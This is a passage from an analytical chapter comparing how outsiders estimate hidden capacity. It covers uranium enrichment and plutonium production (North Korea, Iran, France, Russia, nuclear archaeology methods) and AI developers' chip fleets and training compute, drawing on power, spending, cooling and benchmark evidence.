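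## Output from counted machines: centrifuges and AI chips

A centrifuge plant or an AI data center contains thousands of small, nearly identical machines, whereas a production reactor is one large machine. An outsider who knows the number of machines at a site and the capacity of each can multiply them to get the site's total capacity. This is measured in SWU a year for centrifuges and in H100-equivalents for chips.

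### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product that contains more uranium-235 and a waste that contains less. Course notes from MIT, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), start from two balances, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Suppose the plant turns natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, and the waste contains 0.3%. The feed is then (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms, of which 217 end up as waste.

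The effort depends on these masses and on how far apart the shares are. Physicists measure it with a function V that is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

In the example, V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed:

1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

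A centrifuge that performs 4 SWU a year would therefore need 48 years to make the kilogram. A plant with 2,000 of them can perform 8,000 SWU a year, enough to make about 41 kilograms.

Most of the work comes early, while the plant is handling large amounts of dilute material. By the same formula, about 72% of the 193 SWU is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.5%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, and about 98% by the time it reaches 60%. A plant that makes only reactor fuel therefore does most of the work needed for weapon material.

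### Yongbyon in 2010

In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a plant of this size to three visitors from Stanford University, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. According to Hecker (2010), *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, the chief process engineer said it held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades (groups of centrifuges connected by pipes) and had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU per machine. The engineer would not give the machines' dimensions, so the visitors estimated them by eye at 20 centimeters across and 1.8 meters high. Hecker heard that the rotors contained iron and inferred that they were probably the steel rotors of the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge based on a German design.

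Hecker concluded that the plant could make up to 40 kilograms of HEU a year if the North Koreans rearranged its cascades. The engineer said the waste contained 0.27% uranium-235. At that level, a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 202 SWU, so 8,000 SWU gives 39.7 kilograms. The calculation agrees with Hecker's figure, but both depend on what the engineer said. The visitors couldn't confirm that the centrifuges were running.

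The visit also showed that the plant was well beyond most analysts' estimates. Hecker himself had expected a few small cascades. The plant stood in the middle of a site that satellites photographed regularly, in a building that Hecker had entered in February 2008, when it was part of a fuel factory. Wood, Glaser and Kemp had explained in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) why such plants are hard to find. A typical one uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a restaurant kitchen, so it doesn't stand out in infrared images. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little gas.

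### North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium

The IPFM tables that accompany Kristensen and Korda's chapter give North Korea a possible HEU stock of 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 780 kilograms, and the ends are a factor of 2.4 below and above it. In 38 North's interview *Estimating North Korea’s Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021), Hecker considered 25 kilograms a reasonable amount for a North Korean uranium bomb. At that amount, the stock would be enough for 13 to 74 bombs.

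Much of the spread comes from plants that outsiders suspected but hadn't seen. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) gave median estimates for the end of 2014 of 100 kilograms if North Korea had one production plant and 240 if it had two. Hecker was convinced in 2010 that a second plant existed, because the North Koreans must have learned somewhere how to build the first. But in 2021 he still doubted public reports that it was at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

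Hecker's group at Stanford tried to get around the problem by estimating how many centrifuges North Korea could have built anywhere, given the special materials and parts it could buy or make. The group put capacity at about 175 kilograms of HEU a year and the stock at 600 to 950 kilograms at the end of 2020. *North Korea's Stockpiles of Fissile Material* (Hecker, Braun and Lawrence, 2016) had estimated a stock of 200 to 450 kilograms.

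Much better evidence arrived in September 2024 and January 2025, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges. Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, placed the halls at Kangson and Yongbyon. From the photographs and the sizes of the buildings, they counted 12,464 machines in five halls. Assuming 4 SWU a year per machine, they calculated that the halls could produce 232 kilograms of HEU a year. South Korean intelligence made a similar estimate of 10,000 to 12,000 machines and 200 to 240 kilograms, according to the Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea’s newly unveiled HEU facility as Yongbyon*.

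A count made in 2025 doesn't show how long the machines have been running. Lair and Lewis date the main Kangson hall to 2003 and the Yongbyon halls to between 2010 and 2022. If all these halls had made weapon-grade uranium at full capacity from the end of the year each was completed, they would have produced about 2,700 kilograms by the start of 2025, about 1,500 of them in Kangson's main hall. That is well above IPFM's upper figure, so if the machine count and IPFM's range are both right, some of the machines must have started late, run poorly or made something else. Operating history is also disputed for older plants, including the one that made France's HEU.

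The performance of each machine matters less. In *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, VERTIC, a London verification research group, assumes that each machine produces 3.7 to 4.7 SWU a year, which would put the annual output of 2,000 machines between 38 and 49 kilograms. The photographs show casings that fit the P-2 type but not how fast the rotors spin, and Wood and colleagues note that in practice performance rises with roughly the square of the speed. A rotor that spins 10% faster would do about 21% more work, so an improvement inside the casing could push output above VERTIC's range.

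Analysts also don't know what the plants have been producing. The engineer at Yongbyon told Hecker that the plant made 3.5% enriched uranium for a small power reactor under construction that would hold 4 tonnes of fuel. With 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, making that fuel takes about 17,000 SWU, which could instead produce 90 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Hecker thought it likely that Yongbyon made 3.5% enriched uranium and sent some of it to another plant to be enriched further. If so, the two plants were stages of one process. To credit each plant with making HEU from natural uranium, an analyst would need to know that both had the right arrangement of centrifuges and enough feed.

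VERTIC found the cascades visible in the photographs consistent with designs for low-enriched uranium, but North Korea could enrich their product further by feeding it through again, or could have other cascades that it did not photograph. VERTIC nevertheless revised its estimate of highly enriched uranium from between 280 and 2,100 kilograms at the end of 2023 to "up to 1.8-2.6 tonnes" at the end of 2025. The new range is much narrower partly because VERTIC now uses only one set of its earlier scenarios. The range is best read as the amount North Korea could have made if it used the centrifuges mainly for weapon material. South Korea's unification minister gave a similar upper limit of 2,000 kilograms in September 2025, according to Arab News' *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025).

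### The plant shown in June 2026

On June 3, 2026, a state newspaper reported that Kim had visited another enrichment plant. The report didn't give the location, as Davenport (2026) notes in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, but analysts were already watching a likely building at Yongbyon. The building had a roof by April 2025, and the IAEA's director general mentioned it publicly that June because it resembled Kangson. By March 2026 the IAEA was also comparing the two buildings' power supply and cooling, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Knowing what an earlier plant looked like helped analysts find this one before North Korea revealed it, which they had not done with the plant revealed in 2010.

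Lair and Lewis were less successful at predicting the plant's size. In 2025 they expected 3,936 to 5,248 centrifuges, based on a hall 95 meters long and 24 wide. After the visit, VERTIC counted about 9,184 centrifuges and estimated that these could add 160 kilograms of HEU a year at full operation, as Open Nuclear Network reports in *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The plant has centrifuges on two floors. Lair and Lewis's middle scenario had 4,592 machines, so two floors arranged that way would hold 9,184.

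The IAEA reported room for up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (2026). Lair and Lewis assume 164 machines per cascade, for a total of 4,592. VERTIC's count implies 328 per cascade, close to the size of the six cascades that Hecker saw. An estimate of machines based on the number of cascades can therefore be off by a factor of two if the analyst doesn't know how many machines each cascade contains.

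With the new plant, VERTIC puts North Korea's total capacity at 90,900 SWU and 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is 242 SWU per kilogram, compared with 215 in Lair and Lewis's figures and 193 in the ideal calculation. Real cascades lose some of their work to breakdowns and imperfect mixing, so a figure above the ideal is reasonable, but at 193 SWU per kilogram the same centrifuges would make 471 kilograms a year, about a quarter more.

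Uranium supply may keep North Korea's HEU output below what its centrifuges could produce. Park, McNulty and colleagues studied satellite images of the country's only confirmed uranium mill, at Pyongsan. They estimated that a year of maximum production could supply one fuel load for the plutonium reactor and about 100 kilograms of HEU. Making 375 kilograms of HEU a year would take about 82 tonnes of natural uranium, at 218 kilograms for each kilogram of HEU. The mill could supply more for enrichment in years when the reactor needs no fuel, and North Korea may have older stocks or another mill. Without these, some of the new centrifuge capacity could be short of uranium.

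### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran's two main enrichment plants had a combined capacity of 59,000 to 78,000 SWU a year in February 2025, according to the tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda's chapter. That is somewhat more than Lair and Lewis's figure for North Korea's plants at the time. But IAEA inspectors had access to Iran's enrichment plants and their records, so they did not need to estimate its stock from the number of centrifuges. The IAEA reported that Iran had 274.8 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on February 8, 2025, and 408.6 kilograms on May 17.

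Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Iran's stock would have reached around 445 kilograms by mid-June 2025 if it had kept growing at the February-to-May rate of about 1.4 kilograms a day. This extrapolation covers only the amount before the attacks. It doesn't show how much survived, where it is now or whether anyone has enriched it further. As of March 2026, IPFM listed the material as "unsafeguarded" and the state of production as uncertain. Outsiders still have a much better starting point in the last inspection figures than they have for North Korea, but those figures become less useful if Iran moves, loses or adds to the material.

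### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

AI chips are much harder to hide than centrifuges because they use so much electricity. At 160 watts per square meter, one floor of the new hall at Yongbyon would draw about 0.4 megawatts, as much as some 250 H100s with their supporting equipment. OpenAI reported data-center capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last of these figures into a number of chips:

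| Step | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 megawatts | – |
| Correction for rounding | 0 megawatts | −34 to +34 |
| What the figure includes | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of the figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of the computing equipment | 1,950 megawatts | 1,441 to 2,291 |
| Delay between Nvidia's sales and use of the chips | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 |
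| Total equipment power per watt of server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The third row covers whether OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts was the power of the computing equipment alone or of whole data centers, including cooling, which OpenAI didn't specify. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. Under the second, the power available for computing would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI prefers the first partly because the second leads to a surprisingly low number of chips, just over a million. That is sensible, but it means that expectations about the answer have influenced one of the inputs.

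The analyst must next work out which chips use the power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, based on its rated speed for 8-bit numbers. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would therefore have supported about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it had used only H100s, or about 2.4 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new chips matched what Nvidia had been selling shortly before. This is reasonable because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, but nobody outside the company has published a count of the actual chips.

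A second estimate uses spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI works out the rate of spending at the end of each year and divides it by the price of running one H100-equivalent for a year. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.14 to 2.41 million), 6% below the estimate from power.

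The estimates probably agree more closely than the method's accuracy justifies. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was 506,000 H100-equivalents and the estimate from power was 384,000, a difference of about a third, although the intervals overlap. The 2025 figures are consistent, however. If OpenAI's fleet grew exponentially from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, it averaged about 900,000, and spending of $16.3 billion comes to roughly $2.07 per H100-equivalent per hour, within the range of $1.50 to $2.50 that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024.

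Neither estimate is meant to include the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting those chips as OpenAI's could raise the total by up to about 25%.

### Anthropic: a rival's estimate

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in looking larger than a competitor, so Epoch AI uses a wider range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

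Anthropic also uses three families of chips, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounts for about 52% of the power and provides 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the others provide about 977. At Epoch AI's median of 1,380 megawatts, this gives the published estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The exact mix of chips matters little here, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

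Reported spending suggests a smaller fleet. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, whereas the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the two figures may follow different accounting rules.

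The first explanation would have to account for very fast growth. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it based its estimate on spending. It divided $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 an hour and the 8,760 hours in a year to get 209,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates imply that Anthropic's fleet grew 5.7-fold in 2025, while its annual spending grew 2.7-fold. Some of the fleet's apparent growth may come from the change in method between the two dates.

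Counting chips at known sites gives a minimum for a developer's total. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000 more. Anthropic rents other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is plausible, but the counts from these two sites alone are not enough to establish it.

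### Reading a data center from outside

Like the Khushab reactors, a data center has to release nearly all its power as heat, so large sites have rows of chillers, fans or cooling towers that are visible from above. An analyst can count the units in a satellite image, identify the model or measure the fans, and look up how much heat each can remove. Images taken over several months also show when the operator added units.

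Permits provide a separate check. Planning documents may give the size of the buildings and the cooling equipment, and air-quality permits often list the number and rating of backup generators or gas turbines. Substations and power lines limit how much electricity can reach the site. A permit describes what a company is allowed to build, so the analyst still needs images to see how much has been built.

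Suppose a site has 120 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and a sixth of them are spares. The remaining 100 can handle 200 megawatts. If all the heat comes from computing equipment, the site could run about 138,000 H100s or about 96,000 GB200 chips, which are 242,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment is a good guide to the site's maximum power, but an analyst also has to know the type of chip to estimate the site's computing capacity, which will be lower if some of the halls are still empty.

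This kind of evidence works best for a company that keeps most of its chips in a few places. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis at about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of the total for xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, was there, and its interval is the narrowest of the five in Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates:

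| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies divide their chips among several uses, and even a perfect count of the chips would not show how they are divided. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which also runs some of DeepMind's models for customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

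### Capacity and use

The same difficulty arises within a laboratory. At 40% utilization of their 16-bit speed, 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But OpenAI also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments. Epoch AI thinks that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and about half for research and development, which includes training.

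Most of the research share probably goes to experiments instead of final training runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each company's released models, converted it to chip-hours with an assumed utilization, and multiplied by an assumed hourly price:

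| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the cost of the research behind those models from the total. All the shares are of spending, not FLOP. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

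A share of 10 to 25% based on only three companies is a rough guide at best. If half of OpenAI's capacity went to research and development and a tenth of that to final runs, final runs would account for only 3 × 10²⁶ of the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An estimate based only on the number of chips would then overstate the compute in final runs by a factor of 20, far more than the uncertainty in the chip count. A company can also concentrate its chips on one large run for a few months, so a yearly average is a poor estimate of the size of any single run.

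North Korea's centrifuges pose a similar problem, but the low-enriched uranium they produce can be stored and enriched further. If the country made 3.5% uranium for years and didn't burn it in a reactor, enriching that stock to weapon grade would take less than a third of the work needed to start from natural uranium. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant could begin this conversion within days. Chip-hours spent answering users' questions can't be reused for training, so past capacity is a better guide to how much HEU a state could soon have than to how much compute a company has used to train a model.

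## Evidence left behind: isotopes, gases and benchmark scores

Estimates from running time or counted machines depend on how the owner operated the equipment, which is often secret. Producing fissile material also leaves physical traces that can last for decades after a plant closes. Researchers call the study of these traces nuclear archaeology. Training an AI model leaves few such traces, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the finished model's test scores, price and speed.

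### Graphite from plutonium reactors

Many plutonium production reactors, including every one that made Russia's weapon plutonium, have a core of graphite blocks. Operators replace the fuel frequently, but most of the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life. The graphite isotope-ratio method uses the graphite's total exposure to neutrons to estimate how much plutonium the reactor ever made.

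Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs:

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

R₀ is the natural ratio, about 0.25, and R is the ratio in the sample. σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons and is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimeters for slow neutrons. Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter. If R is 0.10, the fluence is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (3.8 × 10⁻²¹), or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimeter. The analyst doesn't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the natural ratio is nearly the same everywhere.

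*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes the rest of the procedure. A drilling machine in the fuel channels cuts samples about 1 centimeter wide and 2 centimeters long from known positions. Technicians clean the samples and measure their isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. A computer model of a fuel channel and the surrounding graphite then converts each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimeter of fuel. At BEPO, an early British reactor, the result for one location was about 0.16 grams per centimeter. The analyst fits a smooth three-dimensional map to the local results and adds up the plutonium for the whole core.

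In a reactor that has run for many years, almost all the boron-10 may be gone. Analysts can then use titanium, whose isotopes change much more slowly.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the method between 1995 and 1997 on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The team did not know the operator's figure for the plutonium produced, according to Reid, Gerlach and colleagues' *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* (1997). From 90 samples, it estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2%, or about 190 kilograms. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002) report in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* that the estimate was within 0.3% of the operator's records, a difference of about 11 kilograms.

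Such close agreement was probably partly luck. With a standard error of 5.2%, an estimate would fall within 0.3% of the true value only about one time in 20. The operator had also supplied the reactor's design and fuel history, which a secretive state might withhold. Wood, Reid and colleagues put the standard error at 7% with about 30 samples for a reactor analysts know very little about, and thought better information could reduce it to about 2.6%. Any of these figures is much smaller than the uncertainty of about a third in Pakistan's plutonium stock.

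Jung and Göttsche (2022) are more cautious in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*. They find that gaps in a reactor's operating history and uncertain nuclear data can significantly affect the result, which could make it hard to match with a state's declaration. The samples show the neutron exposure, but the analyst also needs to know what was in the fuel channels. As at Savannah River, undetected tritium production would lead to an overestimate of the plutonium. A state also loses 1 to 2% of its plutonium when extracting it from the fuel, so even a perfect estimate is slightly higher than the amount separated.

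Russia would be the most valuable place to use the method. In 1995 the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov gave two estimates of the country's total weapon-plutonium production, 125 and 150 tonnes, within a few weeks of each other. He later stood by the lower one. If analysts could estimate the output of each of Russia's 13 production reactors to within 5%, and the errors were independent, the total would be accurate to 5% ÷ √13, or about 1.4%. Wood, Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the errors would not be fully independent. Past accidents and replaced graphite linings would also complicate the sampling.

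American and Russian scientists tried the method at three reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, in the late 1990s, but IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* notes that no quantitative results have appeared. According to IPFM, North Korea agreed with the United States in 2008 on verification measures that included graphite samples, but denied agreeing to them after Washington removed it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism. Israel, India and Pakistan have used heavy-water reactors, which have no graphite, so analysts would need to find another part of the core with suitable impurities.

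### Depleted uranium from enrichment plants

The best evidence of how much HEU an enrichment plant has made is its waste. Each kilogram of 90% enriched uranium leaves about 217 kilograms of depleted uranium, which operators often store for decades in cylinders beside the plant. The plant has no component whose isotopes change with the amount of HEU it has made, and many plants switched to making reactor fuel after their military production ended.

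Natural uranium contains a third isotope, uranium-234, at about 0.0055%. Enrichment removes it from the waste along with uranium-235. For a given amount of uranium-235 left in the waste, the amount of uranium-234 depends on how highly the plant enriched its product. The natural concentration varies somewhat between mines, but a waste sample can usually show whether the plant was making HEU or only low-enriched uranium at the time.

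Uranium-234 also decays very slowly into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium in a sample indicates when the plant processed it. Samples from many cylinders could therefore give a timeline of HEU production. To estimate how many tonnes were produced, analysts would need further information, such as how fast natural uranium entered the plant.

A state hiding a tonne of HEU would also have to hide over 200 tonnes of waste and forge the records of the uranium it enriched. But waste can be missing for other reasons. Armies use this waste, depleted uranium, in ammunition, and the United States fed waste from two of its enrichment plants into a third to extract more uranium-235.

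South Africa gave up its nuclear weapon program in 1991 and then let the IAEA check its account of what it had produced. Inspectors audited operating records, visited the plants and took many measurements. They found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. This was a relatively easy case because the program was small and had a simple layout, its depleted uranium was still available, and its staff cooperated.

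In a less encouraging test in the mid-1990s, US government experts analyzed five samples from the Portsmouth and Paducah enrichment plants to see what a foreign inspector might learn. They detected no HEU in the three samples from Portsmouth, even though that plant had produced uranium enriched to as much as 97% until 1992. They did find uranium-236, which forms in reactors, and traces of weapon-grade plutonium, apparently an impurity in uranium recovered from reactor fuel. A few samples without HEU are thus weak evidence that a plant never made any, though they may reveal a good deal about plutonium production elsewhere.

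### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

Analysts need access to a site to sample its graphite or depleted uranium, but they can look for krypton-85 in the air of another country. This radioactive gas forms in about 0.28% of uranium-235 fissions and stays in the fuel until the operator dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. The gas then usually escapes through the plant's chimney, because krypton hardly reacts with anything and is difficult to trap. Its half-life of nearly 11 years is long enough for it to spread around the world.

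At a yield of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, making a kilogram takes about 3 × 10²⁴ fissions, which produce about 8.4 × 10²¹ atoms of krypton-85. These atoms undergo about 17 trillion decays per second. If the krypton from a whole tonne of plutonium spread evenly through the atmosphere, each cubic meter of air at ground level would have about 0.004 more decays per second. In the mid-1980s the total from all sources was around 1 decay per second per cubic meter, so a program that had produced many tonnes could make a noticeable contribution.

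Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi used this relationship in the mid-1980s to set an upper limit on Soviet plutonium production. They started with the krypton-85 in the whole atmosphere and subtracted the releases from other countries' plants, after allowing for radioactive decay. The remainder was the most that Soviet plants could have released. It gives only an upper limit on weapon plutonium because it also includes gas from Soviet civilian and naval fuel, and any foreign releases they missed.

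The subtraction makes the relative error larger, as it does when a present stock is calculated from past production. Decay also weakens the evidence about early production, since only about a seventh of the krypton released in 1955 was left in 1985.

Measuring krypton-85 works best for a country with a large plutonium program. Separating ten kilograms of plutonium would release only enough of the gas to add about 0.00004 decays per second to each cubic meter of the world's air, so detecting a small producer would require samples from much closer to its plant. Enrichment involves no fission, so it produces no krypton-85 and the method can't measure HEU production.

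### How much highly enriched uranium France has

France has published no figure for its military HEU, and outside estimates differ by a factor of up to four. The tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda's chapter give 25 ± 6 tonnes, but a note mentions a much lower estimate, between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 tonnes.

The lower figures come from *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014). France enriched its uranium at Pierrelatte by gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas against a porous barrier and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 pass through a little more often. The plant had four units, which raised the uranium-235 content to 2%, 7%, 25% and finally 90%. All the weapon-grade uranium had to come from the last unit, so Philippe and Glaser calculated how much that unit could make.

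This estimate of production uses published data, without access to the site. The unit had 1,150 stages, and its gas flow was a sixtieth of the first unit's. Each stage multiplied the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1.00193. These figures imply an output of about 580 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. The running time is based on a report that some of the original compressors had passed 200,000 hours in June 1995, plus 5,150 hours for the period until the plant closed a year later. Over those 23.4 years, the unit would have produced about 14 tonnes of HEU, plus or minus 2. The earlier estimate was 35 tonnes, plus or minus 5.

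IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2013* estimated France's remaining stock at about 6 tonnes by subtracting from production the roughly 9 tonnes used in reactors and weapon tests. It also considered that France might have improved the barriers and compressors at Pierrelatte to keep up yearly output when the plant began running only from April to October in 1984. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and China had all upgraded their diffusion plants, in some cases doubling the capacity. If Pierrelatte made 600 to 700 kilograms every year until 1996, its total production would be 18 to 21 tonnes, and about 10 tonnes would remain.

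Upgrades account for the difference between 6 and 10 tonnes. Most of the gap between these figures and 25 tonnes comes from the plant's assumed capacity, which earlier estimates put at about 300,000 SWU a year. At 193 SWU per kilogram, a plant of that size could make about 1,550 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or 36 tonnes in 23.4 years, close to the older production estimate. In Philippe and Glaser's model of the whole plant, it needs only about 111,000 SWU a year to make 600 kilograms.

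They accept that the real capacity was probably higher, because Pierrelatte also made less-enriched uranium for uses such as naval fuel, which their model leaves out. Both views of the plant could therefore be partly right, since its first three units may have done much more work than the weapon program needed while the small last unit limited the output of weapon-grade uranium. The lower estimate seems better supported because it accounts directly for that limit, but it depends on a few published numbers about the original equipment and assumes that France did not build up a separate stock of 25% enriched uranium. With no French declaration and no direct evidence about upgrades, SIPRI still prints the older figure in its table and the newer ones in a note.

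Samples from the plant might have helped settle the question. Philippe and Glaser explain that solid uranium particles collected on the barriers throughout the plant's life. Measuring the thorium-230 in individual particles could in principle show when the plant was running, and dating them to within two or three months would be precise enough to distinguish production periods from long shutdowns. But when France dismantled the plant, workers ground up the barriers, mixed them together and sealed them in concrete.

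The compressors are a possible substitute. Each one from the first unit still held about 900 grams of a uranium compound after cleaning, though analysts would learn less about weapon-grade output from these than from parts of the last unit. They would also have to rely more on the age of the particles than on their quantity, because Philippe and Glaser's model of how fast the deposits build up predicted only about a three-hundredth of the amount found on the first unit's original barriers. Philippe and Glaser attribute the mismatch to problems in the plant's early years.

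### Training compute from benchmark scores

A company may keep its training runs secret, but anyone who can use the finished model can test it. Models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate training compute when it has little information about a model's design, data or hardware.

It first collects the scores of models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the score to compute. A simple version is:

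s = a + (b − a) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the score and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The lowest score, from guessing, is a, and the highest possible score is b. The curve is steepest at m, and k sets how steep it is. To estimate the compute of an undisclosed model, the analyst puts in its score and solves for x:

x = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln[(s − a) ÷ (b − s)]

Suppose an invented test has four answers to each question, so that guessing gives 25%, and let m be 24 and k be 1.5. A score of 80% then corresponds to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 82% to 5.9 × 10²⁴, about a quarter more. A rise from 96% to 98%, also two points, triples the estimate, from 8.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A benchmark that the best models have almost solved therefore gives a poor estimate of their compute.

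Epoch AI combines many benchmarks and checks that the results remain reasonable when it leaves some scores out. It can also restrict the curves to models with similar compute efficiency. For leading models in 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Finally, it considers anything else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

*Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by Epoch AI, gives a "low-precision" estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which allows a rough check. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million would pay for about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million for 3.6 × 10²⁵, which agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimate.

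Epoch AI used a similar statement about cost to estimate that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, relies partly on a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may carry over to Opus 4.

### Price, speed and the GPT-5 estimate

The usual estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the model's size or how much text it trained on, but the model's price and speed give some indication of how many parameters it uses for each token.

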